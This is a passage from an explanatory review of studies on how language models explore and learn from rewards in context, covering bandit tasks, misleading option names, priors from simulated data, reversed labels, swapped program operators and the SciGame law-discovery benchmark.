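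The smallest model also tended to copy whatever action was most common in its context. When Schmied and colleagues gave it histories that repeated one action up to 100 times, it chose that action 96% of the time, even when the action earned low rewards. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy.

To test whether the largest model could work out the right choice, they told it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of each button and act on the result. Its reasoning counted as correct when it gave the highest value to the right button, which it did 87% of the time. But in 64% of those cases it chose greedily, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried instead of the one its own calculation favoured. (The paper's figure of 58% is the share of all decisions that combined correct reasoning with a greedy choice.) Schmied and colleagues call this a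 gap between knowing and doing.

By the researchers' definitions, the greedy choice and the correct one can differ only when the model has never pressed the correct button. The gap therefore consists of cases where the model worked out that it should try an untested button but pressed a familiar one. When the researchers made the models try every button once at the start, performance improved greatly, so the models could choose well enough once they had some information about each option.

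Later studies found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent repeatedly hands work to one of two other agents and can learn which is better. The language models usually settled on one partner within the first few of 50 rounds and kept to it, even when it was the worse one, whereas the UCB algorithm gradually moved to the better one. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that giving options meaningful names can distort the choice further.

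More randomness is an obvious remedy, and it helped in Monea and colleagues' experiments. But *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that raising the temperature, which controls how randomly the model's tokens are drawn, mostly changed how the choices looked and left the underlying strategy in place. These results are compatible because random guesses are useful when a single correct guess reveals the right category for good, as in Banking77. In a noisy bandit, the player has to return to a particular neglected option several times, which a little extra randomness rarely makes happen.

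### What training fixes

Schmied and colleagues also trained the models with reinforcement learning on bandit problems. The smallest model then tried 12% more of the buttons and had lower regret. Adding a reward of 1 during training each time the model tried a new button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. Models trained to imitate records of UCB's choices did about as well as UCB.

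In *When Greedy Wins* (September 2025), Chen, Chen and colleagues examined what such training teaches. They trained Qwen2.5 models on games with five options and 50 turns, then tested them for up to 300 turns. The prompt always gave the history as a summary. One model learned to imitate worked UCB calculations. Two others learned by reinforcement learning, one from the game's own rewards and the other from a reward of 1 whenever its choice matched UCB's. The table shows 64 games for each model with 7 billion weights. A model counts as having abandoned the best option if it never chose that option in the second half of the game.

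| Player | Turns on which it chose the best option | Games in which it abandoned the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy algorithm | 72% | 25% |
| UCB | 81% | 5% |
| Untrained model | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on worked UCB calculations | 81% | 6% |
| Trained on the game's rewards | 80% | 5% |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 86% | 9% |

Training closed the gap in average performance, and the improvement held over games six times longer than those in training. But the trained models were more likely to abandon the best option permanently. These percentages represent only three to six games per model, so the ranking among the trained models means little. It is more interesting that the untrained model never abandoned the best option. With a summarised history, it explored too much rather than too little, so greedy choice isn't a fixed trait of language models.

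The model trained to match UCB's choices also shows how exploration can get lost. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a formula that resembles UCB but replaces the total number of pulls with the option's own:

$$\text{average reward of } a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln (n_a+1)}{n_a}}$$

The bonus for a neglected option no longer grows. With $C = \sqrt{2}$, which matches the UCB1 rule above, lever B would still have a value of 1.18 on turn 5, and the player would pull A again. With $C = 0.5$, which Chen and colleagues used for UCB, B would stay at 0.42 after its one failure, and the player would never pull it again if another lever's average stayed above that. Their explanation is that UCB itself mostly picks the option with the best average late in a game, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitating it by being greedy.

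Training on worked calculations had a different weakness. A model trained only on games with rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic arithmetic errors when rewards were negative, and then often did not use its own results.

### Gathering evidence and using it

In an ordinary bandit task, every choice both earns a reward and supplies information, so it is hard to tell whether a player is bad at gathering information or at earning rewards. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a game that has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets 2 to 15 presses, which earn nothing, and then has to name the biased button. On some turns, one or more buttons are unavailable.

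By Bayes' rule, one red result raises the probability that a button is the biased one from 25% to 37.5%, and one green result lowers it to about 6%. In this game, the best strategy is always to press the available button most likely to be biased. A perfect player succeeds in 67.8% of games. Forty-six people played 100 games each and succeeded in about 61% of them, and the best language models did about as well.

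People and models lost points for different reasons. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player collected. The gap between 67.8% and that rate is the loss from poor sampling, and the gap between that rate and the player's actual success rate is the loss from drawing the wrong conclusion.

| Player | Lost through sampling | Lost through inference |
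|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 points | 5.8 points |
| Models with extended reasoning | 5.1 points | 2.9 points |

Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. The smaller improvement wasn't due to a lack of reasoning about sampling, since one model the researchers examined wrote more about where to press than about the final answer.

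The poor sampling can't be greed in the usual sense, because the best strategy was to press the leading candidate, and the models did this less often than people did. Like the greedy models, though, these models choose actions that give them too little information. A researcher who measured only total reward would miss this, or would mistake better inference for better exploration.

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in a more realistic setting. Five leading models, including GPT-5.4, chose batches of experiments from large sets of possible proteins, molecules or reaction conditions, and then saw the results. Averaged over seven datasets, no model beat the average of the statistical methods, although the models did better than the best statistical method on two datasets.

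Exploration appeared in 92% of the models' reasoning, but the strength of the stated intention to explore was unrelated to how novel their choices were. Their proposals stayed close to experiments already in the context and covered even less of the search space than a simple method that randomly changes one feature of the best candidate so far. Exploration recovered when the researchers removed the history from the context.

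Akke and colleagues conclude that the models acted on their intention to explore but explored poorly. Schmied and colleagues found a different problem in Gemma 2, which identified the right button and then pressed another. An informative choice is much harder to identify among thousands of possible experiments. A tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty helped the models only partly.

### A learning algorithm or resampling?

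There are two main explanations for the successes. A model that reads a record of actions and rewards may run something like a learning algorithm as it generates text, or it may produce a variety of answers and stick with the good ones.

The reported rewards must change which answers the model produces, because resampling alone can't explain the results. The model solved far fewer Game of 24 problems in fifty independent attempts than it did with scores in the prompt, and it never succeeded in Frozen Lake when the rewards were random.

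But a simple form of learning would be enough for that, in which the model imitates the highest-scoring entries in its context with some variation. This would explain why the models in Monea and colleagues' study learned best from correct answers alone, why GPT-4o repeated its first successful route, and why so many models are greedy. Turn 5 of the lever example distinguishes this imitation from an algorithm that tracks its uncertainty, because the imitating model pulls A again while the algorithm goes back to B. Most of the models in these bandit studies failed tests of this kind unless they had a summary, a hint or special training.

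Song and colleagues offer further evidence for a learning algorithm. They asked a model to write the abstracts of papers published after its training ended and scored each attempt by how many of the real abstract's words it contained. Scores kept rising over 200 attempts, long after independent sampling had levelled off. The model can't have recalled these abstracts, so it must have used the scores. But repeatedly making small changes to the best attempt so far would produce the same curve, and writing longer abstracts might too, since this kind of score doesn't penalise extra words.

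They also examined 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3 32B, the components that determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier part of the text. In 29% of these heads, attention to an earlier answer was correlated with that answer's reward, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to the failures. This shows that the model distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, but it would have to do that under either reading.

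The evidence therefore suggests that models can learn from rewards to a limited extent: they shift towards what has scored well, but they often explore poorly. It is less clear how far this weakness extends to the newest models. GPT-6 Astra completed nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with few wasted actions, which requires good exploration. But those games are deterministic, so one try usually shows what an action does in a given situation. Bandit rewards are noisy, so a player has to retry options that have already failed. Testing the newest models on a noisy version of the games would show whether they can do that too.

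### When a simple algorithm does as well

UCB takes almost no compute to run, so a language model needs to offer some other advantage. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which tests a way to improve exploration without training, treats UCB and Thompson sampling as upper limits on performance. The case for using a language model is stronger when the options or the situation are described in text. In April 2026, Berdica and colleagues compared language models with numerical algorithms on such problems.

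One of these algorithms, LinUCB, predicts each option's reward as a weighted sum of numbers that describe the situation, then adds an exploration bonus. It can work with text through embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The table shows total regret (lower is better) on a simulated film recommendation task, averaged over five runs. In the "estimates" column, the language model predicts every option's reward several times, and a UCB-style formula selects an option using the average and spread of those predictions.

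| What determines the reward | LinUCB | Language model chooses | Language model estimates, formula chooses | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from text | 10.2 | 11.5 | 2.6 | 27.6 |
| A language model's judgement | 43.2 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 130.4 |
| A weighted sum of numbers | 36.6 | 190.0 | 65.7 | 256.2 |
| A piecewise rule on numbers | 181.6 | 346.6 | 150.0 | 297.2 |
| Sines and exponentials of numbers | 23.0 | 43.7 | 103.7 | 297.5 |

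The language model was most useful when the reward depended on the text. Even then, on the extracted features, it did much better when it only estimated the rewards and a formula made the choice. When a language model's judgement set the reward, the tested model's lead over LinUCB was within the variation between runs. With the piecewise rule, letting the language model choose was worse than choosing at random. On Banking77, numerical algorithms working on embeddings often matched or beat the language models at a fraction of the cost. That comparison used small language models from 2024, so a stronger model might do better, though it would also cost more.

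Berdica and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb. They recommend a language model if the reward depends on judging what a text means, and a numerical algorithm if it depends only on numbers or structure. When the answer isn't obvious, they suggest running LinUCB on embeddings of increasing length. If LinUCB's accuracy levels off near the language model's while the embeddings are still fairly short, the language model isn't worth its cost. The check requires running the language model at least once for comparison, so the savings come only when the system goes into regular use.

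## How do the names of actions bias a model's choices?

Berdica and colleagues found language models most useful on bandits whose rewards depend on what a text means. But text about the options can mislead. Suppose lever A is labeled "PUMP" and lever B is labeled "BROKEN", but the labels have been swapped. UCB1 pulls the levers as it would without labels, because its formula contains only the number of pulls and each lever's average reward. A language model can't leave the labels out, because they are part of its context. The model also chooses an option by writing its name, so a name that suits the task may have an advantage before the model has seen any rewards.

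### Same game, different names

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured this effect with a simple ten-turn game in which three options pay 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main condition the rewards have no noise, so one try shows exactly what an option pays. Adding noise changed the results little. On each turn, the prompt lists every option's name, how often the model has chosen it and its average reward so far.

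The game came in three scenarios: an abstract bandit, a farmer choosing a field, and a website recommending clothes to a user in warm or cold weather. The researchers kept the rewards the same and changed only the names:

- random combinations of letters and digits
- ranks ("Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward", "Lowest Reward")
- positive, neutral and negative words, such as "fabulous", "typical" and "awful"
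- names that call on knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" for fields, or a tank top and a flannel shirt for clothes

In the helpful-names condition, the best option had the most promising name. The misleading-names condition swapped the names of the best and worst options. Each condition had ten runs.

The most a player can lose is 50 points per turn, or 500 in total, so dividing by 500 puts regret on a scale from 0 to 1:

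$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(75 - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Always picking the worst option gives a regret of 1, always picking the middle option gives 0.5, and always picking the best gives 0. A player who tries each option once and then stays with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 points, for a regret of 0.15. UCB1 also has a regret of 0.15. In the table, regret with helpful names comes before the slash, and regret with misleading names comes after it.

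| Scenario | Names | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1 32B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract bandit | Random | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Abstract bandit | Ranks | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.27 |
| Farming | Positive and negative words | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Farming | Types of land | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Clothing | Random | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
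| Clothing | Ranks | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Clothing | Items of clothing | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |

With random names, Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB1, so it could evidently play the game well. Misleading ranks raised its regret in the abstract bandit to 0.79. OLMo played poorly even with random names. Its regret of 0.47 in the clothing scenario was close to the 0.5 that a player would average by picking an option at random and never changing it. With misleading ranks, it chose the worst item on all ten turns of all ten runs.

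The rewards OLMo saw never conflicted with the name, so its choice is less absurd than it looks. The prompt gives no range for the rewards, so 25 points from "Highest Reward" could well be the most available. Only trying another option would reveal the mistake. Suppose a player tries "Lowest Reward" on the second turn and then keeps to the better of the two. The player loses 50 points once if the names are accurate, but gains 50 points on each of the nine remaining turns if they are swapped. Checking therefore increases the player's total on average if the chance of swapped names is above 10%. This threshold is the same for any gap between the two options, so a player can work it out without knowing the scale of the rewards.

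The name "Highest Reward" also makes a claim about the rewards, in a prompt from whoever set the task, so a model that believes it may simply be following instructions. Words like "fabulous" and "awful" test association more cleanly. When these words were misleading, Qwen's regret was only 0.29 to 0.34 across the three scenarios and Gemini's stayed at 0.15, though OLMo's still reached 0.90 in the clothing scenario.

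Gemini scored badly only with misleading items of clothing, where its 0.56 was close to the score for always choosing the middle option. One of its runs shows how this can happen. The user lived in a cold climate, and the rewards were 25 for the flannel shirt, 50 for the t-shirt and 75 for the tank top. Gemini found that the t-shirt beat the flannel shirt, but in its written reasoning it rejected the tank top as unsuitable for the cold, and it didn't try it. On turn 7 it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that flannel suits cold weather better. Retrying an option can make sense when rewards are noisy, as the prompt suggested they were, but trying the untested tank top would have been a much better use of that turn.

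Models recovered from misleading names in some conditions, but slowly. With misleading ranks in the farming scenario, Qwen lost 95% of the points it could lose in the first three turns and 61% in the last seven.

None of these models was among the strongest available in 2026. Gemini had no limit on its reasoning, whereas Qwen and OLMo had only 150 tokens, so the extra reasoning may explain Gemini's lower regret. The lower regret may also depend on the size of the game. In a version of the abstract bandit with five options instead of three, misleading ranks raised Gemini's regret from 0.27 to 0.60, and Gemini tried fewer than three of the options on average.

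Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem either. On the misleading ranks in the three-option bandit, Qwen3-8B scored 0.95, Qwen3-14B 0.49 and Qwen3-32B 0.79. With ten runs per condition, a single run stuck on the worst option adds almost 0.1 to the average. Small differences between scores therefore mean little, but a rise from 0.16 to 0.79 is far too large to be noise of this kind.

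### Rewards below zero

Subtracting 100 from every reward turns 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the options stay the same, and so does the regret for any series of choices. UCB1 would also make the same choices, because once it has tried every option, each value it compares is 100 points lower.

The language models explored much more when rewards were negative. With misleading ranks in the clothing scenario, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. Gemini's worst result fell from 0.56 to 0.27. But exploring more also made the models lose the advantage of helpful names. In the abstract bandit with helpful ranks, Qwen's regret rose from 0.00 to 0.15 because it tried every action once.

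Austin and colleagues explain this as an expected-scale bias. Rewards in the models' training text are usually positive, so a negative one looks like a failure and suggests that a better option exists. They tested this by varying the reward on the first turn and recording whether the model switched on the second. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative reward, but the size of the reward had no clear effect. Gemini showed this pattern only with the items of clothing.

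The explanation is plausible, but a habit of switching after any loss, which is common in human behaviour and writing, would produce the same pattern. Stating the range of rewards in the prompt could distinguish the two explanations. If the range is −100 to 0, a model that uses this information has no reason to treat −25 as a poor result, but a model that just avoids losses would still switch.

### Warnings and instructions

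Austin and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. They warned the models that names could be misleading, and in a further condition they added an instruction to explore. These are some of the results, again as normalised regret:

| Model and setting | Names | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, abstract bandit, ranks | Helpful | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
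| | Misleading | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| OLMo, clothing, ranks | Helpful | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| | Misleading | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Gemini, clothing, items | Helpful | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| | Misleading | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The warning alone was enough for Gemini, but it changed OLMo's behavior little. The warning even backfired for Qwen in the farming scenario with misleading types of land, where regret rose from 0.28 to 0.45.

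With both the warning and the instruction, regret was 0.25 in all three misleading cases, well below its level with the original prompt, although Gemini did even better with the warning alone. This is a modest achievement, because the model no longer has to judge for itself whether exploring is worthwhile. The longer prompt also increases regret when the names are helpful. For Qwen in the abstract bandit, it adds about 0.17 to regret when the names are helpful and removes about 0.54 when they are misleading, so it lowers average regret if names are misleading in roughly a quarter of games or more. In a longer game that fraction would be smaller, since the regret from trying each option once stays fixed while the regret from staying with the wrong one grows.

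### When a name is good evidence

Half of the meaningful names in these experiments were misleading, but in ordinary life a field called "Arid Desert" is usually a bad place to plant a crop. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, measured how much names can help. They had small language models pick a shortlist from 1,682 film titles. UCB1 then recommended films from that shortlist for 1,000 rounds, with rewards based on real viewers' ratings.

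With ten films, shortlists from Mistral 7B earned about 735 points on average and those from Qwen 2.5 about 672, compared with 570 for random shortlists. With 19 films, both models' shortlists scored above 675, while a shortlist with one film from each genre scored 617. The models' knowledge of the titles was valuable because 1,000 rounds are too few for any algorithm to find the best of 1,682 films by trial alone.

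Meaningful names can also speed up learning. The models that Monea and colleagues tested still learned when meaningless labels replaced the category names, but they reached lower accuracy.

Newer models may also be better at using past rewards. When Harris and Slivkins gave GPT-5-mini the full results for five coloured buttons or five adverts, it always picked the option with the highest average. Repeating the test with misleading names would show whether such a model still follows the results when a name contradicts them. Semantic Bandits doesn't settle this, because its models often didn't collect the evidence against the name.

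How far should a player trust a name? Su, Ho and Gureckis (2025), in *Integration of Language and Experience via the Instructed Bandit Task*, treat a verbal hint as a second prior. If $\mu$ stands for the options' average rewards, $h$ for the record of choices and rewards, and $l$ for the hint, then

$$P(\mu \mid h, l) \propto P(\mu)\;P(h \mid \mu)\;e^{\gamma f_l(\mu)}$$

For a plain statement such as "option 3 is the best", $f_l(\mu)$ is 0 if the statement is true of those rewards and $-\infty$ if it is false, so the last factor is 1 or 0. The weight $\gamma$ matters only for vaguer hints, such as "option 1 is around 40". If a plain statement is wrong, the formula gives the truth a probability of zero, and no later reward can raise it. Su and colleagues' simulated player, which approximated the formula with random samples, did recover from a false hint. To be able to recover, an ideal learner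 has to make the factor small rather than zero. Checking the hint is also worthwhile only if some doubt remains.

People seem to keep that doubt when given a hint. Su and colleagues had 61 people play games with five options and 20 turns. Even when a hint correctly named the best option, players tried others for five to seven turns before settling on it. They also recovered from misleading hints, though these were milder than the swapped ranks. In one game, the hint put an option worth 20 above one worth 60 but did not mention the best option, worth 70. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, explored in much the same way, so language models can learn to check a hint even when they have reason to believe it.

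### Letting an algorithm do the checking

A developer can also use a model's knowledge of names and descriptions only once, at the start. *LLM-PriorCB* (2026) has a language model estimate rewards from the text of the situations and options, and turns those estimates into a prior. A bandit algorithm then updates the prior from real rewards. The prior can still be wrong, but the algorithm doesn't reread the misleading text on every turn.

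Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (*Jump Start or False Start?*, 2026) tested how good the starting information has to be to help. They had language models simulate people's choices, for instance between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines with different efficacy and side effects. They trained LinUCB on these simulated choices before running it on real people's answers. To imitate worse starting information, they reversed some of the simulated choices. For vaccine choices simulated by GPT-4o, the table shows how regret changed compared with LinUCB without any starting information.

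| Simulated choices reversed | 1,000 simulated choices | 10,000 simulated choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.8% | −11.5% |
| 30% | −4.2% | −7.5% |
| 40% | −2.2% | −3.0% |
| 50% | +3.9% | +7.8% |
| 70% | +7.9% | +32.4% |

Reversing half of the simulated choices left no information in the data about which vaccine people prefer. The data still did harm because LinUCB treated the 10,000 simulated choices as real observations and so explored too little. Adding more simulated data improved a good prior somewhat but made a bad one much worse.

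Replacing even 70% of the choices with random ones did no clear harm. This fits the table, because a random choice between two options matches the original half the time, so replacing 70% reverses only about 35%. But a model's own errors can do harm. Qwen 3's simulated choices between travel destinations raised regret by about 2% without any added errors.

Agents already face choices like these when they pick among online tools. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as weather services, and rotated each list so that every tool came first equally often. An even split would have required moving 25% to 37% of the choices to other tools, depending on the model. The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the user's request, and small changes to a description could shift the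 choices. Further training on text full of one tool's details strengthened a model's preference for it.

As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues have a model shortlist suitable tools and then pick one at random. This treats providers more fairly, but it would keep sending requests to a tool that often fails. Running UCB1 on the shortlist, as Harris and Slivkins did with a shortlist of films, would let the agent learn from those failures.

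## Can a model learn rules that contradict its training?

A misleading name gives false information about one option, and a player can check it by trying the others. Whole sets of rules can also differ from what a model absorbed in training. Suppose the pump in the cellar runs only while its valve is shut. If the partner says so, the player has to apply one sentence against a strong habit. If nobody says so, the player has to notice that the usual steps fail, give up the old rule and work out a new one from a few observations. Researchers have tested both cases with rules that really hold in the test world. (A user who makes a false claim poses a different problem.)

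### Reversed labels

Wei and colleagues ran an early test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). They gave models 16 worked examples for each label in tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, but reversed all the labels, so that positive sentences were marked "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversal would score well below 50% instead of keeping its usual accuracy.

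When the labels in the prompt were reversed, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, measured against the normal labels, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the reversed labels as reliably as the normal ones, so it overrode its prior in most cases but not all. The older GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. Larger models generally followed the reversed labels better, although they presumably had stronger priors. Training models to follow instructions made them follow the reversed labels less. Google's PaLM dropped as low as 31%, while the versions trained to follow instructions stayed at the level of guessing or above. Kossen and colleagues found that Llama and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones.

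Reversed examples only imply the new rule, whereas *EgoSocialArena* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states altered rules and facts in words, including a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors beat rock. On 100 questions of this kind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74%. Llama 3 8B scored 71% and the much larger Llama 3 70B only 59%, so larger models did not reliably score higher.

### Swapped operators

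*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test using computer programs. Each prompt contained a program in a simplified version of C and formal rules defining what every symbol does. The model had to predict the final value of every variable. In one condition, familiar operators swapped meanings, so 7 + 2 equaled 5 and "<" meant "greater than". In another, the researchers replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely encountered.

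Unfamiliar and swapped symbols both force a model to use the supplied rules, but only swapped symbols contradict its training. If a model does worse with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones, the prior is probably responsible. The table shows accuracy on 162 hand-adapted programs with a median length of 19 lines.

| Model | Usual symbols, no rules given | Usual symbols with rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped symbols |
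|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75% | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 84% | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B | 93% | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 94% | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 99% | 100% | 98% |

QwQ lost 12 points with unfamiliar symbols and 91 with swapped ones, so it could use the rules but kept reverting to the symbols' old meanings. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 12% to 48% with unfamiliar symbols but lowered it from 5% to 2% with swapped ones. Most models could match single rules to their descriptions almost perfectly, so a failure to read the rules can't explain these results.

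Accuracy also depends on how the rules are written, not just on the strength of the prior. Thimmaiah and colleagues kept the swapped symbols and their new meanings the same but wrote the rules in a second notation, which describes execution in larger steps. QwQ's accuracy with the swapped symbols rose from 7% to 71%, while o3-mini's fell from 63% to 41%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro handled short programs almost perfectly but had trouble with long ones. On randomly generated programs with a median of 794 lines, it scored 69% with the usual symbols, 47% with unfamiliar ones and 39% with swapped ones. Most of the loss occurred even with unfamiliar symbols, which don't contradict training. The contradiction mattered more in the second notation, where the scores were 69%, 49% and 26%. These programs execute a median of 86 assignments, and a single mistake can make the final result wrong. If every assignment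 carried the same risk, one extra mistake per 150 assignments or so would be enough to lower accuracy from 69% to 39% in the first notation.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gemini's results on short programs show that at least one of them could already follow a stated rule that contradicted its training. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested open coding models on an easier task. The models only had to predict whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule it broke. They still did especially poorly when symbols had new meanings, but they also did poorly with unfamiliar symbols, so the contradiction can't be the only cause.

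### SciGame

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in October, tests whether models can discover a new rule that nobody has told them. It turns 20 historical laws of science and 24 relations from recent papers into simulated experiments. The papers appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the reported end of the models' training data, so the models should not have memorised them.

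Each law comes in an original and an altered version, with the same inputs and measurements. For a pendulum of length $L$ with a bob of mass $m$, the original period is

$$T = 2.006\ \text{s} \times \left(\frac{L}{1\ \text{m}}\right)^{0.5} \times \left(\frac{m}{0.2\ \text{kg}}\right)^{0}$$

The exponent of 0 means that mass makes no difference. One alteration raises the exponent to 0.25, so a bob 16 times as heavy takes twice as long to swing. Others add a nonlinear transformation and make length and mass interact.

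A model plays under one of three protocols:

- no data, only the description of the experiment
- fixed data, in the main runs four observations that the researchers chose
- chosen experiments, in which the model proposes experiments, sees the results and continues until it is confident enough to answer

There are also two settings. In discovery, the model has to come up with the formula itself. In identification, it receives a formula that contains both versions:

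$$G(x; s) = (1-s)\,g(x) + s\,g'(x)$$

Here $g$ is the original law, $g'$ the altered one, and $s$ a hidden number that is always 0 or 1 in the simulator. The model only has to work out which law holds.

Zhao and colleagues score the submitted formula on inputs the model has not seen. The weak standard requires every prediction to fall within a set tolerance, and the strict standard also requires the formula to match the true one exactly.

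When models had to discover laws from fixed data, none passed the strict standard on any altered historical law. Zhao and colleagues report an average of 58.6% on the original historical laws, although the scores they list for the nine models average 52%. The models averaged about 9% on altered versions of recent laws. The researchers suggest that familiarity with the original laws may keep models from accepting altered ones, since the models did slightly better where they had not memorised the original.

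### How much does the prior explain?

The zero is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. SciGame alters historical and recent laws in different ways, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and the altered historical laws may be harder to write down. One recent law, for instance, uses a straight line to relate temperature to the pressure at which a mineral deep in the Earth changes its structure. The altered version only bends that line into a curve with the same endpoints, which is probably easier to recover exactly than a historical pendulum law with several changes.

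GPT-6 Astra's results in the discovery setting help distinguish between the two explanations. The first figure in each cell is the share of runs that passed the weak standard, and the second is the share that passed the strict standard.

| Data | Historical, original | Historical, altered | Recent, original | Recent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% / 36.7% | 0% / 0% | 23.6% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
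| Four fixed observations | 100% / 66.7% | 20.0% / 0% | 90.3% / 20.8% | 41.7% / 9.7% |
| Chosen experiments | 100% / 63.3% | 95.0% / 1.7% | 100% / 19.4% | 98.6% / 16.7% |

With chosen experiments, Astra predicted the altered historical laws within tolerance in 95% of runs. It could not have done this with the original formulas, which all fail on the altered data. But it found the exact formula in only one of the 60 runs. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit a polynomial, a sum of powers of the inputs, which can closely match the true law over the tested range without having the same form.

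A model can also fail the strict standard after finding the right law. In identification with chosen experiments, Astra passed the weak standard on 97.2% of runs with original recent laws, but the strict one on only 48.6%. It was shown the correct expression in all of these runs, and there was no altered law to accept. A low strict score in discovery is therefore a poor measure of whether a model has accepted the evidence.

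Some of the gap between original and altered laws exists because Astra's prior knowledge helps it with the originals. Without any data, Astra wrote down the exact formula for more than a third of the historical laws. It then needs the four observations only to confirm or adjust what it remembers. For an altered law, it has to infer a new relationship among as many as four inputs, and four observations are usually too few for that. Even a perfect Bayesian reasoner with good knowledge of physics would do better on the originals.

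The prediction scores show that many of the failures with fixed data were less complete than the zero suggests. If $\bar e$ is the average error, measured in multiples of the tolerance, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1+\bar e}$$

Astra averaged 0.999 on the original historical laws but only 0.44 on the altered ones. A run scores 0.44 when its errors average about 1.25 times the tolerance.

Identification is the fairest test of whether a prior keeps a model from using the evidence, because the model is shown both laws and doesn't need to invent a formula. With no data, Astra's answers passed the weak standard on 98.3% of the original historical laws and none of the altered ones, so it strongly favored the familiar laws at first. Four observations raised its score on the altered laws to 100%. The table compares other models, also with four fixed observations and the weak standard.

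| Model | Historical, original | Historical, altered | Recent, original | Recent, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 78% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95% | 45% | 56% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 97% | 58% | 61% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 87% | 40% | 49% | 33% |

Zhao and colleagues' explanation fits the weaker models much better. Luna did 50 points worse when a historical law was altered, but only about 20 points worse when a recent one was. The other two weaker models' scores also fell less on the recent laws, for which they had no memorised formula. Part of the drop may still come from the altered formulas being harder to calculate with.

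SciGame has no equivalent of Thimmaiah and colleagues' unfamiliar symbols. An equivalent version would keep the altered pendulum law but call the inputs $a$ and $b$ and not mention a pendulum. If models found the law more often in that version, the familiar setting would be the cause of their failures. If they did equally badly, the law itself would be too hard to recover from the data.

### Choosing experiments

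Astra's strict success rate on altered recent laws rose from 9.7% to 16.7% (from 7 to 12 of 72 runs) when it chose its own experiments. The rise under the weak standard, from 41.7% to 98.6%, is much more convincing. But the comparison doesn't show that Astra chose good experiments, because it could also run more of them. The fixed protocol allowed four observations, while most of the successful runs on altered recent laws took between 9 and 64 experiments.

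With eight fixed observations, Astra passed the weak standard on 65.3% of the altered recent laws. When it chose its own experiments, it had solved only 30.6% by the eighth. The comparison is somewhat biased against chosen experiments, because a model that asks for more evidence is counted as not having solved the law yet. Still, it suggests that the amount of data mattered more than who selected it.

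Some weaker models did worse when they had to choose. On altered recent laws, GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 30.6% to 5.6% under the weak standard and from 8.3% to 1.4% under the strict one. A language model judge still gave Terra's written explanations 0.815 out of 1, so a plausible explanation of a law is poor evidence that a model can use the law to make predictions.

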